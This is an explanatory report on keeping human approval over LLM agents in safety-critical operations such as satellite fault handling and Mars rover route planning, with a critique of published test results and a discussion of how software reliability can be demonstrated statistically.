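# Human Control and LLM Agents in Safety-Critical Operations

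## What do "human in the loop" and "fully autonomous agent" mean in operations?

Operators of spacecraft, nuclear reactors, aircraft and power grids have begun to use large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. The models read sensor data, search manuals, suggest what has gone wrong and draft commands. In most cases, a person must still approve a command before it is sent. Engineers call this arrangement a "human in the loop" and contrast it with a "fully autonomous agent", which needs no approval, though both terms are less precise than they sound.

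The term "loop" comes from control engineering. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, a motor or switch changes the machine, and the sensor measures again. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (Baker, Wojcik and Phillips, 2025) gives the example of a controller that turns a satellite's solar panels when their current drops, without anyone on the ground having to act. A human in the loop is part of this cycle, because a consequential action waits for that person's decision. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene.

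An LLM agent is a language model connected to tools that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal. The tools matter more than the model here because they let the software act. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as software systems that contain AI models and take actions within an environment. A chatbot that only explains how to reset a switch takes no such action. A copilot only analyses, drafts or recommends, while a person decides and remains answerable. A fully autonomous agent chooses and executes consequential actions without a person's approval.

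In a safety-critical operation, a wrong action can kill people or destroy a system that nobody can replace. Operating most satellites is safety-critical for the second reason. Their power systems are a good example, since they account for up to 44% of satellite anomalies, according to figures in *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (Di, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

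Suppose a satellite with two batteries passes into the Earth's shadow, where its solar panels produce no power, and its telemetry (the measurements it sends to the ground) shows zero current from one battery. A protective switch may have tripped open, the battery may have died, or the battery may be fine and the current sensor may have failed. Unless the sensor is wrong, the other battery is now carrying the whole load and draining faster than planned. A command to close the switch would fix a false trip, but if the switch opened because of a short circuit, the same command could bring down the second battery as well.

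Organisations that deal with commands like that one have had their own research field since the mid-1980s. Roberts describes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* how the field began at Berkeley with studies of US Navy aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. In an interview with Vanderbilt Business, Roberts gave the original definition of a high-reliability organisation as one that works in technically demanding conditions and prevents errors with catastrophic consequences. *Some Characteristics of One Type of High Reliability Organization* (Roberts, 1990) gave an early test, which was to ask how often the organisation could have failed catastrophically and did not. If the answer was tens of thousands of times, the organisation qualified. Such organisations avoid learning their main task by trial and error, because the first error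 could be catastrophic enough to end the operation. This conflicts with how developers usually improve LLM agents, which is to let them fail and correct the failure.

The label describes the record of a whole organisation, including its people, procedures and cross-checks, not the error rate of one component. Researchers have never agreed on a definition, and Roberts concedes that most studies start from organisations the researchers already believe to be reliable. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues criticise the field more sharply, for failing to separate reliability from safety. In the battery case, software that closes the switch every time it finds it open is perfectly reliable but unsafe, because one day it will close the switch on a short circuit.

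### Ability, authority and responsibility

A junior analyst may have the ability to restore a stopped battery, knowing exactly why it stopped and which command would restart it, but no right to order that command. Ability requires data and time as well as skill, so an expert with twenty seconds of radio contact left may lack it. Control authority is the recognised power to order, forbid or stop an action of the operated system, and here it might belong to the flight director. Responsibility means being answerable for the result, which the flight director can be without having entered any commands.

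Designers of human-machine systems try to keep these in a fixed order:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

It is unfair to hold people responsible for what they had no power to order, and unwise to let them order what they cannot carry out competently. An approval process can violate these principles without anybody noticing. For example, a flight director who has two minutes to approve a diagnosis but needs twenty to check it is responsible for a decision they cannot make competently.

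What software can do is separate from what it is allowed to do, but people often mistakenly infer the second from the first. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, uses two separate five-step scales, one for what an agent can do and one for what its owner lets it do. Capability limits how much permission an agent can have, and risk, reversibility and accountability determine how far below that limit it stays. The paper compares this to a capable employee who still has to ask before acting. It also allows a less capable system to have more freedom within a tight boundary. Its examples differ in reversibility. A programming agent's change to a code repository can be undone, unlike a control command to a chemical process, which is the closer match for the battery command.

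This confusion also affects how autonomy is measured. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, reports that most evaluations of an agent's autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A high score is evidence of ability but doesn't show how much authority the agent has.

Roberts reports that in high-reliability organisations, decisions follow the hierarchy in routine work but pass in emergencies to whoever has the expertise, whatever their rank. This finding is about trained people in an organisation that had learned whom to trust with what. Applying it to software would require separate evidence, so it does not by itself justify giving the decision to an agent, even one that understands the battery better than anyone on the night shift.

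### Autonomy function by function

Whether a satellite is autonomous has no single answer, because the stages of a task can be automated to different degrees. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four such stages. An older ten-point scale used a single range from manual to automatic.

For the battery, gathering information means sampling the current and sending the reading to the ground, which machines already do. Analysing it means comparing that reading with the battery's voltage, its temperature and the position of the switch to identify the cause. Deciding means choosing between closing the switch, turning off equipment to save power, and waiting for sunlight. Acting means transmitting the command. A team might automate all of the gathering and most of the analysis, let software suggest a decision,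 and have a person send the command.

"Human in the loop" means only that a person is involved at some point before the action. The term applies whether that person looked at the readings or at the software's summary of them. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. Here, someone who used to diagnose faults now checks the software's diagnoses.

Autonomy also varies between parts of the same machine. Baker and colleagues want it spread through the spacecraft, with each job handled at the lowest level capable of it. Their simplest example is a circuit breaker that opens when the current passes a threshold. If the circuit charges a battery, a little more logic lets the breaker connect the battery when its charge is low and disconnect it when full. This is bounded automation, meaning that engineers fix and test the possible actions and their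 triggers in advance, and it doesn't need a language model. A higher-level system can still override the breaker or change its threshold, much as a person can resist the reflex to drop a hot pan when it might land on someone.

### Where approval stops on the spacecraft scale

*Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) proposes six levels of autonomy for a whole satellite, modelled on those the car and aircraft industries use.

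| Level | What the onboard software does | What needs approval from the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Basic controllability | Switches to safe mode when a reading leaves its limits | Everything except safe mode |
| 1. Ground systems assistance | Reports on the spacecraft's condition and surroundings | Almost everything; the ground still commands the spacecraft |
| 2. Advanced assistance | Forecasts risks and drafts remedies | Every remedy |
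| 3. Partial automation | Carries out its own remedies for faults; drafts mission plans | Mission plans only |
| 4. Full automation | Carries out mission plans and reports the results | Nothing; operators check on a regular schedule |
| 5. Autonomous | Sets the mission's parameters as well | Nothing; operators check occasionally |

The need for human approval ends at Level 3 for faults such as the dead battery, and at Level 4 for decisions about the mission itself. The spacecraft never needs approval to enter safe mode, a protective state for when something goes wrong. So a team could let software reconnect a battery without asking and still require approval for every change of orbit.

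These levels describe software aboard the spacecraft, but an LLM may well run in a control centre on Earth, so "without ground approval" does not mean "without human approval". A Level 0 satellite takes all its orders from the ground, and those orders could come from an agent that no person supervises. A companion paper, Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy*, addresses this by giving the ground its own matching scale, on which fault handling without human approval again begins at Level 3. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) describes another six-level scheme for space, which makes the distinction within a single list by having separate steps for reasoning on the ground "with human control" and "with autonomous control".

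None of these scales is a design specification. Baker and Phillips admit that their terms are undefined and open to interpretation, that the levels give designers little help, and that their likely uses include public relations. They also define authority as an "ability to control", which mixes the concepts that Zheng and colleagues try to separate. *Space segment operability* (2025) is a more formal document from ECSS, the body that writes common standards for Europe's space agencies and industry. It covers the onboard functions that keep an uncrewed spacecraft operable in normal conditions and in "predefined" contingencies. A tripped switch is easier to define in advance than a fault nobody imagined. A system that can reason in general terms looks most attractive for handling unimagined faults, but it is also hardest to test on them.

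### One battery fault, four arrangements

Systems can handle the same fault very differently. In the table, the agent has access to the commanding system, while the copilot has none until a person approves.

| Arrangement | Who notices | Who decides | Who sends the command | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Telemetry analyst | Flight director, with a power expert's advice | Flight controller | The director or controller, until transmission |
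| Copilot with approval | Copilot, which alerts the controller | Flight controller | Controller, or the software after approval | The controller, by withholding approval |
| Agent under watch | Agent | Agent | Agent | A watching controller who reacts in time |
| Agent alone | Agent | Agent | Agent | Nobody in normal running; at most an emergency off-switch |

"Person alone" is a slight exaggeration, because alarms and plotting software help the analyst, and the protective switch acted before anyone on Earth knew of a problem. People diagnose the fault and choose the remedy. Di and colleagues describe a chain of specialists who do this: mission operators establish what state the satellite is in, data analysts look for anomalies, senior experts locate the fault, and a response team works through manuals and old reports to plan the repair. Some intricate faults take them days or months, but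 the battery problem had to be dealt with sooner.

A copilot can shorten the chain to minutes. It reads the telemetry, suggests that the switch tripped falsely, and drafts the command. It might also test the command on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of that particular satellite. The software then stops at an approval gate and cannot proceed until an authorised person approves the command. If the controller is busy or unconvinced, the command is not sent and the battery stays off. The delay is a drawback, but the satellite does not receive a bad command by default. The gate cannot guarantee that the controller really checks the command. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, can make approval a formality.

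When a controller supervises the agent instead of approving each command, commands go through unless the controller stops them. The controller can prevent a mistake only by spotting it before the command takes effect. This requires situation awareness, which means understanding what the system is doing, what that means and what will happen next. The controller also needs a working link to the agent. If the agent runs aboard a satellite that is out of radio contact, the controller has the authority to stop it but no way to do so.

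When the agent acts alone, people learn about the fault from a log, perhaps after the battery is back in service. If the agent closed the switch on a short circuit and lost the satellite, the operator could face a responsibility gap, where it seems unfair to hold any person responsible for the harm because a machine chose the action.

Writers disagree about which of these arrangements counts as "fully autonomous". If the term covers any agent that can take consequential actions without approval, the watched agent qualifies, because its watcher can interrupt but doesn't approve anything. Feng and colleagues set a stricter standard. At their top level, the user can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. One level down, the user is an "approver" whom the agent consults only when it gets stuck or is about to do something consequential. That agent would still have to ask about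 the battery command if it recognised the command as consequential, but Feng and colleagues list this recognition among the unsolved problems.

### The three reasons for keeping approval

Di and colleagues, who built SpaceHMchat, a copilot for satellite power systems, rule out a fully autonomous agent because the work has "high reliability requirements, non-transferable responsibility, and absolute human control authority". Better models would affect some of these reasons more than others.

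Judging whether an agent is highly reliable requires evidence of how often it would choose the right battery command, including during faults it has not encountered before. Operators would need a way to get that evidence before trusting the agent with a satellite. A better model or a better test could change the judgment.

Non-transferable responsibility would still apply even if a model never made a mistake, because it concerns who must answer for the outcome. It is less obvious whether it also requires a person to approve each command. Operators already answer for what their circuit breakers do without anyone approving each trip.

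Human control authority is the hardest of the three to take literally. Satellites open switches and enter safe mode without a human command, so "absolute" cannot mean that a person orders every action. It could mean that people decide in advance which actions a machine may take, or that they can always override it afterwards. An agent with permission to reconnect the battery might be acceptable under the first reading, but under the second that would depend on whether anyone could contact the satellite in time.

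## What do spacecraft teams let language models do?

SpaceHMchat, the copilot whose designers rule out a fully autonomous agent, answers questions about a satellite's power system. It cannot command the satellite, and people decide what to do with its answers. Di and colleagues, most of them at Xi'an Jiaotong University in China, built it because they expect satellite operators to run short of experts. Ground teams detect and resolve 91% of anomalies, according to figures the researchers cite, but SpaceX alone plans about 42,000 Starlink satellites, and senior specialists cannot watch that many around the clock. The researchers intend junior staff to handle routine faults with the software's help, leaving the experts free for the difficult ones.

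### How SpaceHMchat handles a fault

Di and colleagues divide the work into four stages. For each stage, they identify the kind of ability a human needs and choose a technique that gives a language model a similar one.

The model first works out what the satellite is doing, because a current that is normal in sunlight may be a sign of trouble in shadow. Operators write the rules for this as a decision tree, which goes into the prompt. If the solar panels produce more than 1 volt, the satellite is in sunlight. If a piece of equipment also draws more than 0.5 amps, the satellite is performing a task, and the model compares the equipment's power use with the panels' supply. In one published example, the equipment uses 29 watts and the panels supply less than 18, so the model concludes that the panels and batteries are sharing the load. Finally, the model checks every sensor against its normal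 range for that condition. It writes out each step so that a reader can see how it reached its answer.

People write the tree because models cannot yet extract such rules reliably from design documents. Once the rules exist, ordinary software could follow them too. The language model adds a conversational interface and a written explanation, so junior staff can get an answer "without understanding the specific principles and methods". This saves expert time, but the person in the loop may be less able to judge the answer than the operator who used to work it out.

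In the second stage, anomaly detection, the language model runs separate programs that search the telemetry. A user asks in plain language which detection algorithms are available, picks one, changes its settings and tells the model to run it. The model turns each request into a function call, a structured instruction that ordinary software can execute. Di and colleagues recommend a fixed set of functions for the important tools, which makes the calls more dependable and lets the team control what the model may run. Web searches and other extras go through a looser connection. Data analysts still build and maintain the algorithms, but someone with no programming skills can run them.

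For the third stage, locating the fault, the team fine-tunes (further trains) Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download. Senior experts turn records of past faults into questions and answers for the training, each pairing a set of sensor readings with the name of the fault that caused them. The fine-tuned model names the fault and gives its reasons. If it can't identify a fault, junior staff can ask an expert and add the solution to the training material.

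One published diagnosis closely resembles the case of the satellite whose battery shows no current in the Earth's shadow. Battery pack 2 reads zero amps, while packs 3 and 4 supply 0.34 and 0.35. The model concludes that pack 2 has an open circuit, a break that stops current from flowing. It may well be right, but the figures in its answer would also fit a healthy pack 2 with a failed current sensor. At 16.4 volts, packs 3 and 4 together supply about 11 watts, yet the answer gives the power on the main supply line as 16.8 watts. A third pack supplying as much current as each of these would make up the difference almost exactly. That pack could be pack 2 or one that the answer does not mention, since Di and colleagues describe the system as having three packs in one place and five in another. Anyone approving the diagnosis would have to do this arithmetic, or know the hardware well, to tell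 these explanations apart.

The last stage is advice on maintenance. Di and colleagues use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a library for the passages most similar to a question and gives them to the model to base its answer on. The library holds failure reports, design documents, technical standards and records of expert advice. The response team keeps it up to date and consults the model when planning a repair.

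When the user asked about the open circuit in pack 2, SpaceHMchat listed eight possible causes, six consequences and eight remedies, and rated the fault as severe. One possible cause was a protective cut-off after an internal short circuit, in which case reconnecting the battery could be dangerous. The remedies ranged from switching to a spare pack to having a robotic arm or an astronaut replace the faulty one, which would not help the owner of an ordinary uncrewed satellite. Another remedy, in the original Chinese text, wrongly identifies packs 3 and 4 as faulty instead of pack 2. The English translation leaves out the pack numbers, so an English reader would not notice the mistake.

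### What the tests measured

Di and colleagues tested SpaceHMchat with data from a ground rig that reproduces a satellite's power system, including batteries, regulators and a simulated solar array. They introduced 17 types of fault and recorded readings from 33 sensors. Because they had created the faults, they knew the right answers.

| Stage | Result | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|
| Working condition | 50 of 50 correct, in about 3 seconds each | Answers that match the true condition |
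| Anomaly detection | 49 of 50 tasks completed first time, and all 50 after a retry | Tasks in which the software tools ran successfully |
| Fault location | 89.43% correct on over 85,000 samples, in about 49 seconds each | Answers that match the true fault |
| Maintenance advice | 939 of 965 citations traceable; about 2 minutes per search | Citations that lead to a document a reader can open |

The perfect score in the first row depended heavily on the decision tree. Qwen3-235B, the larger model used for this stage, could not identify the condition correctly without the tree. With it, the model got all 350 reasoning steps right, though it added some redundant text to one of them. This is good evidence that a language model can follow a short set of explicit rules, but little evidence of how it would handle conditions that the rules do not cover. How much 50 successes can prove about rare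 failures is a separate statistical question.

The anomaly score shows that the model can start the right program with the right settings, but not that the program finds the anomalies. Di and colleagues leave detection accuracy blank in their results because, they say, it depends on the algorithm the user chooses. That is reasonable for a test of the language model, but an operator cannot learn from these results how many faults the whole system would miss.

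Fault location is the hardest and most informative test. An accuracy of 89.43% on 85,000 samples means about 9,000 wrong answers. Di and colleagues consider this good enough for most common faults, with experts available for the hard cases. But the junior assistant has to recognise which cases are hard, and a wrong diagnosis can be explained as fluently as a correct one. A wrong diagnosis can also affect the maintenance advice. In the published conversation, the user types the diagnosis into the request for advice, and the model looks for remedies for the fault the user named.

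In the 26 cases where a reader could not open the cited source, the model had lost the reference while writing. Di and colleagues found that the content did exist in the library, but they did not count how often a cited document supports the claim attached to it. They also judged all 50 maintenance answers helpful, but a list of remedies can be helpful overall and still contain an item that names the wrong battery.

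The claimed time savings are less well supported. The model took just over two minutes each to search for causes, risks and remedies. Di and colleagues estimate that the same work would take human experts more than 30 minutes, but they give no source or timed comparison. They also say the tool cuts human effort by more than half on complex tasks, without describing a measurement.

A trial of operators working with and without SpaceHMchat would have tested both claims, but neither the main text nor the appendices report one. Di and colleagues present SpaceHMchat as a way for people and AI to work together, but their experiments test only the AI. They call the work an exploratory study and do not report using SpaceHMchat on a satellite in orbit.

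### The case against a fully autonomous agent

Di and colleagues give their reasons for excluding a fully autonomous agent in one sentence of the introduction and repeat them in one sentence of the discussion. They base their requirements of reliability, responsibility and human control on the importance of space missions, the money at risk and, in some cases, national defence and cybersecurity. They do not say how reliable an agent would have to be, which law or principle prevents the transfer of responsibility, or what absolute control would involve in practice.

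The introduction cites three works in support of human-AI collaboration. The first, *Artificial Intelligence for Trusted Autonomous Satellite Operations* (Thangavel, Sabatini and colleagues, 2024), reviews AI in satellite operations and argues for a gradual move towards autonomy. Thangavel and colleagues note that most satellites today can act alone only under specific rules and in specific cases. They treat this as a limit to overcome, and discuss legal and regulatory problems as challenges along the way.

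The second is a handbook chapter by Bensch and colleagues on "human-in/on-the-loop" AI in spaceflight. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an overview that lists the chapter, describes human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control as complementary and gives people the final power to override the system. With a human on the loop, however, agents can still take consequential actions without approval.

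The third comes from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), a professional society, and gives the most direct support. AIAA's *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025) suggests that autonomy is "perhaps best utilized in augmenting humans", because people are better at handling the unexpected and machines are faster and work at a larger scale. But it covers autonomy aboard individual vehicles and excludes swarms and constellations, whereas SpaceHMchat is a ground system that Di and colleagues designed for constellations.

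The same document also defines an autonomous system as one that achieves its goals "within delegated and bounded authority", with little or no human intervention. This matches the looser reading of human control, in which people set a machine's limits in advance. AIAA adds that human intervention is not always possible, so autonomous systems need to handle unforeseen failures safely. This supports Di and colleagues' choice to build a copilot, but not a general ban on autonomous agents.

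Di and colleagues assert the three reasons more than they argue for them, so anyone who wants to rely on those reasons has to look for the argument elsewhere. But an engineering paper does not need a full philosophical defence of its design, and a copilot is a sensible use of a model that misdiagnoses one fault in ten. Di and colleagues also treat the limit to a copilot role as temporary, and expect full autonomy once models outperform people and someone has settled who is responsible.

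### Two drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove on Mars along routes that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had planned. These were the first drives on another world that an AI had planned, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which manages the rover for NASA.

Nobody can steer a Mars rover in real time, because a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach it. Human drivers plan a route as a chain of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, send it to the rover and find out later how the drive went. A bad drive can strand a rover permanently, as happened to an earlier rover, Spirit, when it drove into a sand trap in 2009.

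Engineers first gave Claude data and experience from their years of driving the rover. Claude then used images from a camera orbiting Mars and data on the slope of the ground to identify bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how Claude next put together a path from ten-metre segments, criticised its own draft and adjusted the waypoints. Claude wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a programming language that engineers had developed for an earlier Mars mission.

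The engineers then ran the commands through the rover's digital twin, which they already used every day and which modelled more than 500,000 variables. The simulation let them confirm that the commands would work with the rover's flight software, check where the rover would be at each point and look for hazards along the route.

The rover drivers also reviewed the plan and made small changes. Part of the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Pictures from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely than Claude had. A reviewer who had seen only the orbital images, or only Claude's description of them, would have had less reason to make the change.

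Anthropic's account conflicts with JPL's official one. JPL states that the AI used the same images and data as human planners and created the route "without the input of human route planners". According to Anthropic, Claude did not have the ground-level images, and the drivers adjusted its route before sending it. Both organisations had an interest in presenting the drives as a success, but Anthropic's account is more specific and less flattering to its own product, so it is more accurate to say that Claude drafted the routes and people finished them.

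Once Perseverance had its commands, its navigation system, AutoNav, handled steering around obstacles between waypoints without Claude or the drivers. AutoNav has only the rover's view of the ground and cannot plan far ahead, so it still needs a route from Earth. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres in two and a half hours on the second.

The drives therefore combined two arrangements that people often treat as alternatives. Claude, the general-purpose system, worked as a copilot, because people had to check its plan before it went to the rover. AutoNav, the specialised system, acted without approval, but only to get the rover safely from one waypoint to the next.

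Human approval was also unusually easy to fit in on Mars, because a parked rover can wait while its drivers look at more photographs. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends a human in the loop for separate decisions with plenty of time between them, such as planning a trajectory. A satellite running on its last healthy battery has less time, so an approval process that succeeded on Mars may not work as well for an urgent fault.

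JPL's engineers estimate that Claude could halve the time they spend planning routes. Anthropic does not say whether this includes the time spent checking Claude's work. Neither organisation reports how Claude's routes compare with routes that people planned over the same ground. The two drives show that a language model can draft a usable route with expert help, but they are too few to indicate how often it would draft a dangerous one.

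### Assistants in mission control

The Perseverance drives are an exception because Claude's waypoints reached a real spacecraft. In *A Scalable Architecture for Integrating AI and Non-AI Agents*, Feiteirinha, Vicente and Palladino (2025) wrote that the use of AI in mission control systems was still "virtually non-existent" in May 2025. They were writing about their work at EUMETSAT, which operates Europe's weather satellites, and they attributed the lack of AI to high stakes, strict safety requirements and old software. Some of this software uses communication protocols that modern AI tools do not support, and even small changes need exhaustive tests. Operating procedures also tend to assume that a person will make the critical decisions.

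EUMETSAT therefore began with maintenance of the control systems, which does not act directly on the satellites. When something goes wrong, engineers often have to recreate the problem on a simulator before they can fix it, and this can take days. Feiteirinha and colleagues built a system in which an engineer describes a task in ordinary language, and a language model chooses a service that can do it and sends the request there. That service might be another AI agent or a conventional program such as a satellite simulator.

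The system can also check whether a problem report is missing important information, look for earlier reports of the same problem, search technical documents and compare a maintenance procedure with the equipment's current state. The team tested these uses with the simulators and control software of real missions, including Sentinel-6, a satellite mission that EUMETSAT operates for the European Union.

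These agents can do more by themselves than SpaceHMchat because they can start and control simulations. EUMETSAT can allow this because a bad command to a simulator wastes some time, while the same command to a satellite might end a mission. The agents are not connected to a live control system, so this protection does not depend on the model being right or on an engineer spotting a mistake. Connecting them to one without adding new safeguards would remove the protection.

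Feiteirinha and colleagues describe an initial deployment of the EUMETSAT system, in which maintenance teams set up their own combinations of agents for tasks from routine checks to complex investigations. They report that recreating a problem now takes hours instead of days "in many cases", though they do not say how many cases they compared. This is evidence about maintaining ground software, not about operating satellites.

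Document assistants may be the next step towards live operations. *A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations* (2026) describes a possible use at the German Space Operations Center, where operators have to analyse large amounts of technical data and respond quickly to unexpected events. An assistant could find the relevant information for them, both in training and during a mission, using the same basic technique as SpaceHMchat's maintenance stage. It would have no control over the satellite, but an operator who receives the wrong page of a manual during an emergency may send the wrong command.

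Much of the data from space missions is too confidential to send to an outside cloud service, which limits the models operators can use. Di and colleagues chose Qwen models partly because of this concern, since operators can download them and run them on their own computers. The choice of model for a control room may therefore depend on who is allowed to see the data as well as on which model gives the best answers.

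Researchers have gone further in simulation, where they have let language models fly spacecraft directly. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) reviews some of this work, but its own language model proposes, runs and analyses the experiments that produce and validate controllers, and never commands a vehicle. The model has to repeat each result under different random conditions before reporting it. Engineers can examine the finished controller before they decide whether to fly it, and the language model plays no part in the flight.

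## Can an LLM agent be shown to be reliable enough to act alone?

The answer depends mostly on how rare failures have to be. A satellite operator who could accept one wrong command in a thousand could test an agent against that standard with about two days of simulation. Nobody could test an agent, or any other software, against aviation's standard for failures that bring down an airliner.

### How rare failures have to be

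Safety engineers decide how rare a failure must be by how much harm it would cause, so a failure that would kill hundreds of people has to be much rarer than one that would injure a single worker. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours (cited in Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026).

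Much of industry uses IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as the one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and each further level is ten times stricter, up to fewer than one per 100 million hours at SIL 4. If the plant needs the function no more than once a year, the limits apply to failures per demand instead, and range from one in ten at SIL 1 to one in 10,000 at SIL 4. To qualify for a level, a system must also meet requirements for how engineers develop it and how well it detects its own faults.

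Neither target applies to ground control of an uncrewed satellite. A bad command can destroy an expensive spacecraft but rarely endangers anyone, so the operator largely decides how much risk to take. Di and colleagues demand high reliability but give no number, so nobody can say whether an agent has met their standard.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an agent makes a wrong decision with probability *p* each time, and its mistakes are independent of each other. The chance that it gets *n* decisions right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A poor agent can have a lucky run, so testers ask how large *p* could be before a clean run became a surprise. The usual threshold for surprise is 5%, which gives

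(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. This value of *p* is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate may be far lower, but if it were any higher, a run this long without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty.

SpaceHMchat's perfect score on working conditions, 50 out of 50 with Qwen3-235B, leaves a bound of 5.8%, so it is compatible with a mistake in every 17 cases. A claim of one mistake in a thousand needs about 3,000 clean tests, and one in a million needs about three million. For failures per hour, hours of operation take the place of tests:

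| Target | Dangerous failures allowed | Failure-free operation needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 per 100,000 hours | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 per million hours | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 per 10 million hours | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 per 100 million hours | 34,000 years |
| Catastrophic failure in aviation | 1 per billion hours | 340,000 years |

One failure during the test raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the test has to run about 1.6 times as long.

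Running many copies at once saves calendar time. If SpaceX launched all of its planned 42,000 Starlink satellites with the same agent aboard, they would log three billion hours in about eight years. But the whole fleet would be flying with an unproven agent during those years, and the hours would count as separate evidence only if the satellites failed independently.

### The classic case against testing

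In the early 1990s, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, made this argument about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Software that just met this target would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

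Butler and Finelli then looked at two shortcuts. In the first, developers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Using records from six real programs, Butler and Finelli found that the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams each write a version of the program, then use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence predicts. Testers can't measure how often versions fail together either, because failures that rare take as long to find as failures of the whole system.

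Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for a year without failing should give about even odds that it will survive another year. That year provides very little evidence about how the program will perform over the next thousand. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

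These arguments are about extremely low failure rates in systems that react many times a second. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a system makes one decision a day and each decision takes a tenth of a second to test, the million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. They set the exception aside because aircraft controls are not slow systems of this kind, but an agent that diagnoses occasional satellite faults might be.

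SpaceHMchat takes 49 seconds per diagnosis, so one computer could run 3,000 simulated faults in 41 hours, and a hundred computers could run three million in 17 days. Producing the faults is harder than running them, because the test needs thousands or millions of realistic faults that differ from each other, each with a known correct diagnosis.

### What other evidence can add

Airliners fly with software that nobody has tested for 340,000 years, so regulators evidently accept other kinds of evidence. Rabanser and colleagues describe the aviation software standard DO-178C as requiring deterministic behaviour, explicit operating conditions and extensive verification. Other industries require a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The evidence can include mathematical proofs, design reviews, simulations, operating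 history and tests.

Some engineers still want to measure software reliability where they can. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that this is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all cases. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a team that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

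A safety case can also combine modest claims into a stronger one. For example, an agent might propose a dangerous command once in a thousand decisions, while a small separate program blocks dangerous commands. The program is simple enough for engineers to examine every path through it, and they judge the chance that it contains any flaw to be one in a thousand. A dangerous command gets through only if the agent errs and the program is flawed, so engineers can conclude that the combined risk is at most one in a million without testing three million cases.

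The second number is the weak point because it is a judgement rather than a measurement. If the engineers have misunderstood how the battery fails, their mistake may affect both the tests they gave the agent and the rules they wrote for the blocker. Simulation has a similar limit. It can expose the agent to rare faults that might never occur in years of ordinary operation, but only to faults that somebody thought of.

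Part of this evidence is also unavailable for language models. Much of the confidence in conventional software comes from reading its code, but nobody can read a model's billions of numerical weights to see what it will do with a tripped switch. A safety case for an LLM agent would have to rely more on tests, or on the simpler parts around the agent.

### Why agents are harder to certify than ordinary software

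In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that applying this definition requires three things that LLM agents lack.

Defining an agent's reliability requires a clear idea of what counts as failure. An agent might reconnect the right battery after skipping the check for a short circuit, and engineers could reasonably disagree about whether that was a success. The definition also requires a known mix of demands, so that testers can draw a fair sample, but an agent may meet documents, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. It also requires fixed operating conditions, and an agent's conditions drift as the software and data around it change. An operator can partly solve these problems by giving the agent a narrow job. An agent that only reads telemetry and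 may only reconnect batteries has a far more definite set of demands than one with a web browser.

Even with a narrow job, testers can easily count the same evidence twice. Running one fault many times shows how steady the agent is on that fault and says nothing about the others. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, a paper from Microsoft, separate the two sources of uncertainty. If testers run *M* different tasks *N* times each, the variance of the average success rate is

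(τ² + *s*²/*N*) / *M*

Here τ² measures how much the agent's true success rate differs from task to task, and *s*² is the average run-to-run variance within a task. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, whereas adding repeats of the same tasks shrinks only the second.

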